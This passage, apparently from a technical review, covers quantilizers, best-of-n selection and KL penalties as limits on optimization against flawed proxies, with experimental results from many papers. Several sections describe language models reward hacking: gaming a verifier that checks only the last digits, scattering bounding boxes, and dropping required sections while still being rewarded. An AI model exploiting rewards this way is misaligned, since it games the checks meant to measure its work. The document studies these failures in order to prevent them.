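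There may not even be a stable k. The comments on Carey's post discuss a school that hires at random from teachers whose pupils' test scores pass a threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake. But teachers know about the threshold, and one participant points out that nobody has shown their gaming of it must be limited. The same problem could arise with any base distribution drawn from people who know how the system will rank them.

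*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold as it interacts with its surroundings. An earlier result by Taylor points towards an answer. If the proxy differs from the true goal by at most k on average over the base, the strategy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer, and k determines its q. The agent should act only if that guarantee is better than doing nothing. In the bell-curve example, if doing nothing is worth as much as an average ordinary action, it should act only when k is below about 0.4.

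Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposed getting the error figure from data. The system first learns from labelled examples to predict a plan's true value, keeping a range of possibilities rather than a single estimate. Its designers then test the predictions on ordinary plans held out of the training data, which gives a bound on how wrong the predictions are for such plans. Selecting the top fraction q of plans can multiply the average error by at most 1/q. The system considers every possible true goal that fits the bound and picks the distribution over plans that does best under the least favourable one.

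In Gillen's toy example with 40 plans, better information about the goal loosens the limit from q = 0.63 to 0.36, then 0.1, and finally 0.02. The result is often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans because the estimates of their value are too uncertain.

This replaces a guess about k with a measurement, but the measurement can be very conservative. Gillen cites a program that reads handwritten digits, for which the theoretical bound on error was about 16% and the actual error was about 1.8%. A limit based on such a bound would be far stricter than necessary. The test also covers only plans that resemble the test data and whose outcomes people can judge. The bound provides little information about new kinds of plan, which a strong system is most likely to find. Gillen accepts that the method would severely restrict what a system can do until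 researchers get much better at teaching systems what people value.

The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project that followed up this work, examines what an agent would have to know about its goal for full maximization to be the wrong procedure. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal would not need a separate limit, because its expected values would already account for its possible mistakes. The case for a limit therefore depends on designers doubting that a system's beliefs about its goal are well calibrated.

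Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a different measure of reliability, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that a reference policy meets. They train an agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward with that correlation. For any policy that stays within those situations, the improvement over the reference is at least

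$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

Here m is the policy's average proxy score in standard deviations above the reference's average, and χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference has a weight, relative to the proxy score, of √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 at r = 0.9 and about 10 at r = 0.1.

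For a quantilizer, χ² equals 1/q − 1. Under the bell curve with r = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement peaks at about 0.64, near q = 0.2, and disappears by about q = 0.04. Even a strong correlation therefore justifies only mild selection if the aim is a guaranteed improvement. However, this guarantee holds even when hidden effects can be both good and bad, a case where Carey found that only imitation has a guarantee. The results differ because Liu and colleagues limit how widely the true reward varies across the reference policy's behaviour, whereas Carey limits only the average hidden effect.

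In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes moving away from the reference. Someone must again supply the correlation, because the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues treat the correlation as a setting that trades robustness against fidelity to the proxy, so a developer who wants more performance can assume a higher value.

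### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper also describes a variant called targeted impact, meant to capture more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. According to MIRI's summary, the designers require the system to have low impact only in a restricted domain that they specify.

For example, suppose each of the car painter's plans has two parts, the finish of the paint and the painter's conduct outside the workshop, and that neither affects the other in the base. If hidden costs come only from the conduct, the designers can let the system search for the best finish in a million while it chooses its conduct from the top tenth. The ceiling on hidden cost is then 10 times the base's. A quantilizer that selected whole plans as strongly would have a ceiling 10 million times the base's.

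In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn writes that the condition at the end of Taylor's section on targeted impact is exactly the condition for an ordinary quantilizer, so the variant seems to produce the same algorithm. Jermyn suspects a misunderstanding and asks for an explanation, but the replies to the post do not provide one.

In the car example, the two algorithms differ because only one of them restricts the choice of finish. The improvement comes entirely from knowing that the finish has no hidden downsides. If the glossiest paint is toxic, a search through a million finishes will probably find it, and the limit on conduct will not prevent that. An ordinary quantilizer does not depend on this knowledge, which was much of its appeal.

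### Finding the turning point in practice

A developer could do without k by using what Neth calls chill optimization. The developer builds the best available proxy, lets the system optimize it until the true value starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better proxy. The developer needs to know only whether the true value is improving, not by how much. The method does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the true value might fall from the first step.

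Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy leads to the best outcome under stronger assumptions. The designers keep changing the proxy so that it always tracks the features that currently matter most and least, while everything else stays fixed. Neth points out that the designers must therefore measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that if they could do this, they would have little need for a proxy.

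Stopping in time is also difficult. Harm may appear long after the choices that caused it, or in something nobody measures. True value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and a developer who stops then will give up useful work. Stopping also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

In the happiness and beauty example, a developer who watches only the proxy sees x rise at every step from 3 to 4.25. The developer cannot tell from this that the true value began to fall when x was near 3.6.

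## Experiments on choosing among sampled outputs

Unlike most developers, researchers running an experiment can score outputs on the true goal as well as the proxy, so they can look for the turning point directly. They usually keep the base distribution fixed, select from it more and more strongly, and record both scores as they go.

### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Carey's 2019 test of quantilizers used three tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and travel forward, but the proxy is how far it leans forward on average. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward is that score minus a penalty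 for the time the ball spends trapped.

Human players supplied 901 demonstrations of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of pinball. For each task, Carey trained the quantilizers with five random seeds and compared them with both a network that imitated all the demonstrations and an agent that learned by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

The maximizers found a loophole in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Larger values of q barely improved on imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

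Carey's paper is inconsistent about the values of q. Its description of the method gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear success was at 0.01, which is outside the range in the method description.

A strict filter of q = 0.01 leaves only about nine demonstrations in Mountain Car and about four in pinball, even fewer than in Hopper, which may explain some of the weak results. In pinball, even the proxy score did not clearly rise as q fell, so the filter was hardly selecting at all. The best result came in Hopper, although Carey's theorems give quantilizers a useful guarantee only in pinball.

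The experiment also can't show how strong selection must be before it does harm. As q approaches zero, a quantilizer copies the highest-scoring human demonstration, whereas the maximizers could try anything, including behaviour no human player had shown. Their failures could therefore come from stronger selection, the wider choice of actions, or both. Best-of-n avoids this problem because every output comes from the same model, whatever the value of n.

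### How best-of-n compares with a quantilizer

Suppose a program ranks all the outputs of a base model by proxy score, with u = 0 for the worst and u = 1 for the best. The chance that all n draws fall at or below rank u is uⁿ, so the winner's rank has the density

$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{\,n-1}.$$

A quantilizer has a density of 1/q over the top fraction q and zero everywhere else. With q = 1/n, its density has the same maximum as best-of-n's, which is n, so the two methods have the same ceiling on hidden cost. Best-of-n's density falls gradually below the top of the ranking, while the quantilizer's drops to zero at its cutoff. The output best-of-n picks is on average 1/(n + 1) from the top, about twice as far as the quantilizer's choice. In average rank, best-of-n is therefore closer to a quantilizer with q = 2/n.

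The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence is

$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula is exact when no two outputs tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a real language model, which can produce the same output twice. A quantilizer at q = 1/n has a divergence of log n, so for large n the divergence of best-of-n from the base is lower by about one natural-log unit. The table also gives each method's average proxy score when scores follow a bell curve.

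| n, or 1/q | Best-of-n: KL bound | Best-of-n: score above the base's average, in standard deviations | Quantilizer: KL | Quantilizer: score above the base's average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 4.6 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 3.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 9.2 | 3.96 |

Choosing among 100 draws gives about 65% of the gain in score that choosing among 10,000 gives, and choosing among ten gives 40%. If the true rewards and the proxy's errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the same percentages hold for true reward, however noisy the proxy is, because noise shrinks the gain by the same factor for any number of draws.

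Monteiro Paes and colleagues found, using models of one billion and seven billion parameters, that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on reward for a given drift for n from 1 to 10,000. A developer who caps n therefore gives up some reward, but could recover little of it by switching to another method with the same drift. The researchers scored the selected outputs with the same reward used to select them, so their comparison could not have shown a fall in true performance.

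The density also limits how suddenly average true performance can fall. One more draw changes the output only if the new draw wins, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). Going from 100 draws to 101 can lower the average by at most about 1% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Doubling n replaces the winner half the time and could lower the average by up to half that gap. A decline is always gradual from one draw to the next, though it can look steep on a chart where each step doubles n. Because the limit applies to averages, a single answer can still be very bad.

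### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this turning point in experiments with language models, and later studies start from their result. They used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true goal and trained proxies on its rankings of pairs of outputs. They could therefore score any number of outputs against the true goal, but that goal was another model's score, which may differ from what people want.

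Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point after which true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise. If r(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u, the threshold for best-of-n satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/n), roughly the top 1/n of outputs. Raising n moves probability into that group from everything below it. True reward rises as long as the top group is better on average than the outputs it displaces, and the threshold is where this advantage disappears.

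Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation using a sample of outputs that have both scores. The developer needs true scores only for this one-time calibration and could get them from a judge too expensive to run on every request. The chosen n depends on the base model, the proxy and the kind of task in the sample.

They also state a theorem that, as n grows, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They claim this for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. If r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, for example, the average true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100), which changes direction twice. It rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at about n = 26, and then keeps rising, regaining its earlier peak by about n = 85.

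Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that does hold: the curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against rank. If true reward rises with rank and then falls, the curve against n has a single peak, and the best policy is to stop at the first decline, as Neth's chill optimization does. But in the example above, chill optimization would stop at n = 4 and miss the better results at large n.

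In the first of two sets of experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this faulty region was only the top 5% of responses, best-of-n's performance still suffered at moderate n, because the chance of choosing a response from that region is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% at n = 5 and 92% at n = 50. A softer rule, soft best-of-n, also draws n outputs but picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. When tuned, it got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

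A calculation with a more severe fault shows how much the choice of n can matter. Suppose true reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.95 over the bottom 95% of ranks, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top rank.

| n | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The best n is 6. Halving or doubling it lowers the reward by only about 6%, so a developer who sets a slightly too strict limit loses little reward. Using ten times the best n gives a worse result than taking the first output.

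For the second set, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a gold reward model. In half the conditions, they added noise to a quarter of the preference labels. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall, and tuning n recovered the peak. Other proxies disagreed with the gold model at every level of selection. For these, the best policy was to use the base model alone, so even the strictest setting, q = 1, loses no performance.

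### A better proxy postpones the decline

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the peak with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Here ε is the root mean squared error of the proxy on the base model's ordinary outputs, which gives the typical size of its error. C measures how much more often the comparison policy produces its outputs than the base model does. The first term is the loss from drawing too few outputs to find a good one, and the second is the loss from picking outputs that the proxy overrates.

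The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the second grows with the square root of n. Ignoring the logarithm, the best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the proxy's error to an eighth justifies drawing four times as many outputs. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the second loss does grow this way. The decline in those cases is gradual, since the loss doubles each time n quadruples. A developer can't set n from the formula without knowing ε and C, and both can vary between prompts.

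In the experiments, several small language models generated about 20,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics and chemistry problems. Four reward models served as proxies, and correctness was the true goal. The table gives the change in accuracy for one of the language models, Mistral-7B, at n = 8,192. The percentages are relative to the accuracy of a single unselected answer, so +100% means that accuracy doubled.

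| Proxy and its number of parameters | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (college mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −12% | −2% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +22% | +13% | +47% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +58% | +37% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +64% | +22% | +102% |

With OASST as the proxy, nine of the eleven combinations of language model and task ended less accurate than a single answer, though the losses on MMLU were no larger than about the margin of error. On GSM8K, accuracy with OASST rose with n at first and then fell. The three larger proxies improved accuracy even at n = 8,192, where the ceiling on hidden cost is 8,192 times the base's. Selection this strong therefore need not reduce true performance if the proxy is good enough.

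Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with a more pessimistic selection rule, tuned separately for each case. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, with OASST as the proxy, performance fell 12% under best-of-n but rose 4% under the pessimistic rule. With ARMO-RM, it rose 64% under best-of-n and 53% under the pessimistic rule. A limit that helps with a poor proxy can therefore reduce performance with a good one, and developers may not know which kind they have.

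However, correct final answers are an easy true goal, since the experiment would count a right number as a success even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues expect that a stricter test, such as whether a whole proof is correct, would be harder for best-of-n.

### Which proxies fail at the top

A proxy can be accurate on average and still fail when used to select outputs, because best-of-n depends mostly on the highest scores. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% by proxy score. Two studies from 2026 examine these high-scoring outputs and reach different conclusions about what a developer has to measure.

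Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) argue that the right strength of selection depends on how the proxy scores are distributed near their maximum. Their analysis favours strong selection when very few outputs score near the maximum, since a weak rule would seldom pick the rare good ones. It favours more cautious selection when many outputs do, because the proxy's errors then have more influence on which output is chosen. They call this second case heavy-tailed, although the term usually means that extreme values are rare but very large.

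They tested n from 1 to 1,024 on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests, with at least 4,096 responses to each prompt. Under best-of-n, true reward rose at first and then lost part of the gain, while under a pessimistic rule it levelled off early. The results varied with the pairing of model and proxy. On MMLU with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM, best-of-n did as well as any rule they tried, but on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM the pessimistic rule was the better choice. Hsu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, report the results at intermediate n as curves, which bend over gradually, and give no number for the loss from stopping early.

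Hsu and colleagues also measured the distribution of scores for each of 500 AlpacaFarm prompts and found large differences between prompts. A single n would be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others. Their method estimates the shape of the top scores for each prompt and adjusts the selection to match. It reached higher true reward than the fixed rules in many of their tests. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 outputs, so the method offers little benefit when only four are drawn.

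Gui and colleagues argue that best-of-n declines only if true reward falls with rank somewhere near the top, and that this can't be detected from the proxy's scores without some true scores for comparison. They tried to predict where a cap on n would help from the spread of the top scores, but did worse than chance. They could not test Best-of-Tails itself on the same data, which lacked the information needed to rescale the scores.

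They also analyze the case where a proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error. An extreme score can come from a very good output or a very large error. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score more likely comes from a good output, and true reward keeps rising towards its maximum as n grows. With somewhat fatter tails (the Laplace distribution), true reward levels off. With much fatter tails, a huge error is almost as likely on a poor output as on a good one, so the highest scores are hardly related to quality and true reward falls back to the base's average.

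Average true reward can fall further if poor outputs have the noisiest scores. The top scores then come mostly from poor outputs, and best-of-n ends up worse than a random choice. In one such simulation, true reward fell by 1.94 standard deviations between its peak and n = 512. A proxy that fails this way can still look accurate. One such proxy ranked the better of two outputs first 83% of the time.

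The simulations with independent errors mostly matched the theory up to n = 512. Bell-curve errors never produced a decline. Errors with the fattest tails produced one at every correlation between proxy and true reward that Gui and colleagues tried, but the decline came later and was smaller when the correlation was higher. Errors with only slightly fat tails had not produced a decline by n = 512, although the theory predicts one at larger n.

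These results complicate the earlier calculation, in which a limit greatly reduced performance when scores followed a power law. That calculation assumed that the rare high scores represented real value. If they come from fat-tailed errors instead, a maximizer ultimately gains nothing from them, and the limit reduces performance only slightly. A developer who sees only a long tail of proxy scores can't tell which case applies.

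### How often selection goes wrong in practice

Gui and colleagues then tested four real reward models by using them to score answers from a seven-billion-parameter language model, which wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in a 500-problem subset of MATH. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as n, the number of answers to choose from, increased. With the Tulu reward model, accuracy on MATH peaked at n = 64 and was half a percentage point lower at n = 256. That difference was well within the margin of error, so stopping at 64 caused no measurable loss of accuracy. With Skywork, accuracy was still highest at n = 256.

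With the question hidden, Tulu's peak on MATH moved to n = 4, and accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The decline was no longer clear when the reward model received a masked or shuffled question in the normal format, so the unusual format may have caused some of the decline.

A wider test used a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt, covering five tasks and 13 reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, outputs in the top eighth by score were at least as good as the average output. The six exceptions all involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems, where wrong programs were unusually common among the highest-scoring outputs. Gui and colleagues did not establish why.

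| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best n | Loss in correctness by n = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

For three of these reward models, any selection made the programs worse on average. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so a large proxy can fail too. The failures also occur at very low settings. A best n of 1 or 2 is within the one to four attempts that Codex offers, though Codex users can run the code before they choose.

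Gui and colleagues tested a remedy. They used half of each task's prompts to check whether true reward was low among the top scores and, if so, to choose a cap on n. They measured the effect on the other half. Compared with using n = 32 everywhere, the caps raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points in the six exceptions, so nearly all of the benefit came from those six. A version of soft best-of-n did about as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points.

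A selective cap of this kind gives up little performance because it does not restrict n where the proxy works. It requires true scores for a sample of outputs, which are easy to get for programs with tests but hard to get for business advice. The developer may not need a special statistic. Gui and colleagues designed a measure to predict where caps would help, but the rate at which the proxy ranked a correct answer above a wrong one predicted this almost as well.

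Passing such a test at one value of n gives little assurance about much larger values. Suppose a proxy goes wrong only in the top thousandth of outputs. At n = 32, the selected output comes from that group about 3% of the time, so a test could easily miss the problem. If the developer later raises n to 1,000, the share rises to 63%.

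## The drift penalty in language-model training and why developers drop it

Unlike best-of-n, which only selects among a model's outputs, training changes the model itself. The KL penalty is the closest thing to an optimization limit that is widely used in training. It was a standard part of training on human feedback, but in 2025 several groups that train models to reason removed it, a real case of developers loosening a limit.

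### What β controls

Training with the penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the model's KL divergence from its reference. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls the penalty a common addition, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that it preserves fluency and diversity. The penalty also guards against the model seeking loopholes in the reward. In training on human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings, and its predictions are most reliable for text similar to what people rated.

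The effect of β is easiest to see with a reward of 1 if an answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. The exact solution then multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). The last column of the table assumes the reference model passes once in 10,000 attempts.

| β | Factor by which the odds of passing rise | Pass rate at the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
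| 0.04 | 72 billion | almost 100% |

The experiments described below used values of β from 0.04 down to 0.0001. In principle, any of these values would let a model pass nearly every time. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, so at these values the penalty mainly pulls the model towards the reference during training.

The penalty also affects which passing answers the model gives. All passing answers earn the same reward, so the exact solution raises their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their proportions from the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the reference distribution restricted to passing answers. A quantilizer samples from this same restricted distribution when its q equals the share of answers that pass. With β at zero, every mixture of passing answers scores equally well, including always using the same trick, so in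 theory removing even a tiny penalty can lead to a very different model.

### Why developers removed it

Reasoning models popularized another kind of reward, which comes from a program called a verifier. The verifier checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code that the model wrote. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Developers often train on such rewards with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

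In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO*, a modified form of GRPO without the KL penalty, along with its code and data. They explain that training on human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it near its starting point. A model that learns to reason at length can move far from that point, so they consider the penalty unnecessary. This explains why the penalty would hinder training but doesn't show that the extra drift would be harmless.

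Elsewhere, *DAPO* says that learned reward models usually suffer from reward hacking, and gives this as the reason for rewarding correct final answers instead. The paper does not use this to justify removing the penalty, but a reward that cannot be gamed would leave the penalty little to prevent, because a high score would mean a good result. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explicitly calls rewards from exact checks "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy".

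Other researchers argue for removing the penalty mainly so that the model can explore more freely. The penalty on a word fragment depends on the logarithm of how much likelier the fragment has become, which has no upper limit. If the reference model would choose a fragment once in a million times and the new model chooses it half the time, the logarithm is about 13. With a penalty weight of β = 0.04, each use then subtracts about 0.5 from the reward. Two such choices cancel the reward for a correct answer, and a new way of reasoning may need many of them.

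Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because it requires a frozen copy of the reference model for comparison. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the size used in *DAPO*, the copy takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to run every answer through that copy.

The *DAPO* team was under pressure to match a competitor's published score. Their first GRPO run scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same base model. They set out to close that gap and finished at 50, with half as many training steps. The penalty might have been one of the obstacles, but they do not list rivalry among their reasons for removing it, and nothing in their explanation suggests that they saw it as a safety measure and gave it up to compete.

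Their results also do not show that removing the penalty helped. The paper lists the score after each of five changes, and removing the penalty is not one of them. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from skipping questions that the model always or never answered correctly. Another change loosened a limit. GRPO discourages any single update from raising a word fragment's probability by more than about 20%. The team raised this limit to 28% so that rare choices could become more likely faster, and the score rose from 36 to 38.

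### Models can game a fixed rule too

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested a deliberately weak verifier. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows that a rule can be as easy to game as a learned reward. It does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had planted the loophole and shown the model examples of its use beforehand.

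Loopholes also arose by accident. Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialThinker*, trained models to answer questions about pictures and to mark the relevant objects with boxes. When they added a reward for well-placed boxes, the model scattered boxes over the picture, which let some match by luck. Its accuracy on the questions fell from 74.9% to 23.7%. Rewarding the right number of objects brought accuracy back up to 61.7%. It reached 76.3% once the researchers counted only objects relevant to the question and rewarded boxes only when the answer was correct.

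In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for writing in a format with separate sections for its observations and its answer. The model sometimes left out the observations and still received the reward. After they added a reward for length, some outputs contained extra empty tags.

Both teams used a KL penalty in their standard settings, with β set to 0.01 by Batra and colleagues and 0.0001 by Liao and colleagues. Penalties this weak evidently still allow models to seek loopholes. Batra and colleagues solved the problem by rewriting the reward.

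### Training with and without the penalty

The effect of removing the penalty on performance varies a great deal between experiments. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. With GRPO, removing the penalty raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%. Accuracy rose by two points on one set of school problems but fell slightly on competition problems. With the paper's own reward, which also favours concise answers, removing the penalty lowered the average from 54.1% to 53.3%. The penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.001, so these results show the effect of removing a limit that was already very loose.

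Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, compared training without the penalty to training with a β of 0.04, which they describe as common practice. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on MATH problems with GRPO, DAPO, and a related method, GSPO. They then tested the models on MATH, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts was correct, and on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong. The last columns give the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

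| Model and method | MATH, with penalty | MATH, without | TruthfulQA, with penalty | TruthfulQA, without | Calibration error, with penalty | Calibration error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 51% | 61% | 48% | 35% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 3 billion, DAPO | 57% | 66% | 48% | 31% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 3 billion, GSPO | 59% | 70% | 47% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 60% | 72% | 58% | 41% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

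Models trained with the penalty scored 9 to 12 percentage points lower on MATH in these four comparisons, and the two remaining comparisons, which used the larger model, show the same pattern. But the penalty kept factual accuracy close to that of the untrained model, which was 49% for the smaller size. Without the penalty, factual accuracy was 13 to 17 points lower than with it, and the models also became worse at recognizing questions that have no answer. These losses are hidden costs in the sense used here, since the training reward counted only correct mathematics. A developer who tested the models only on mathematics would see a clear case for removing the penalty.

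Li and colleagues attribute the damage to how the reward is applied. A correct final answer makes every step in the solution more likely, including faulty ones, and a wrong answer makes every step less likely, including sound ones. They tested this by training on only one kind of answer at a time. With correct answers alone, removing the penalty raised the MATH score from 45% to 50% and lowered the TruthfulQA score from 47% to 38%. With wrong answers alone, removing it lowered both scores, with MATH falling from 40% to 29%, so the gain from removing the penalty depends on having correct answers to reinforce.

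With pictures as input, the penalty sometimes improved performance on the task itself. On CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, Batra and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model averaged 73.7% with the penalty (β = 0.01) and 71.9% without it. The penalty raised the score on questions about depth and distance from 72.5% to 76.3%, but made little difference on two-dimensional questions.

Liao and colleagues tried removing the penalty because other researchers recommended it, but found that training could then easily collapse. A weak penalty, with a β of 0.0001, was enough to prevent the collapse with no apparent loss in performance. They suggest the collapse may be specific to their kind of problem.

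The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tracked a three-billion-parameter model on MathVista, a test that combines mathematics with pictures. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and was ahead at most points in training. Its score later began to fall, while the penalized model's kept rising steadily, so a comparison that stopped early would have favoured removing the penalty. The penalized model also did better on general tests throughout. Hong and colleagues attributed the decline to forgetting, as the model moved further from what it had known at the start.

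Some developers have responded by restoring the limit. Hong and colleagues describe MM-Eureka, a system that trains without the penalty in its first stage and brings it back in the second. Another system, OThink-MR1, gradually raises the penalty during training. These schedules let a model explore first and then protect what it has learned.

These comparisons measured accuracy, factual reliability and stability, but not how often each model exploited its reward. They are therefore good evidence about performance but only indirect evidence about loophole-seeking.

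### The same β with a moving reference

A developer can also loosen the limit without changing β, by updating the reference model from which the penalty measures drift. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) allows either a fixed reference or a moving average of the model as it trains. Some training set-ups go further and periodically replace the reference with the current model. This resets the measured drift to zero, so the model can drift just as far again for the same penalty.

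The effect is simple to calculate if each round of training reaches the exact solution. One round multiplies every output's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant that makes the total one. If that result becomes the next reference, a second round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds, the model is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where π₀ is the original reference. This is exactly the model that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore amount to one round at β = 0.01, although the configuration file still lists 0.1.

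Drift from the original model grows even faster than the number of rounds. If rewards follow a bell curve and β equals their standard deviation, each round raises the average reward by one standard deviation and produces a drift of 0.5 natural-log units from the latest reference model. After ten rounds, the average reward has risen by ten standard deviations, but the drift from the original model is 50 units, a hundred times the figure after one round. A developer who measures drift only from the latest reference model will still get 0.5 in each round.

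A moving average has a similar but smoother effect. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each update, it trails the model by about a hundred updates. It restrains a sudden change but hardly affects a steady one, however far the model goes. The restriction on single updates that *DAPO* kept has the same weakness, because it compares the model with its own recent version. If a word fragment's probability rises by 28% each round, it can go from 1% to above 90% in 19 rounds. These rules slow drift, but only a fixed reference limits how far the model can move in total.

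The same arithmetic applies to the forum proposal, made in reply to Jermyn, to retrain a generative model on its own outputs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.43, three rounds of training with the reference model updated each round can make an output up to about a thousand times as likely. Three rounds of retraining on the top tenth of outputs have the same ceiling.

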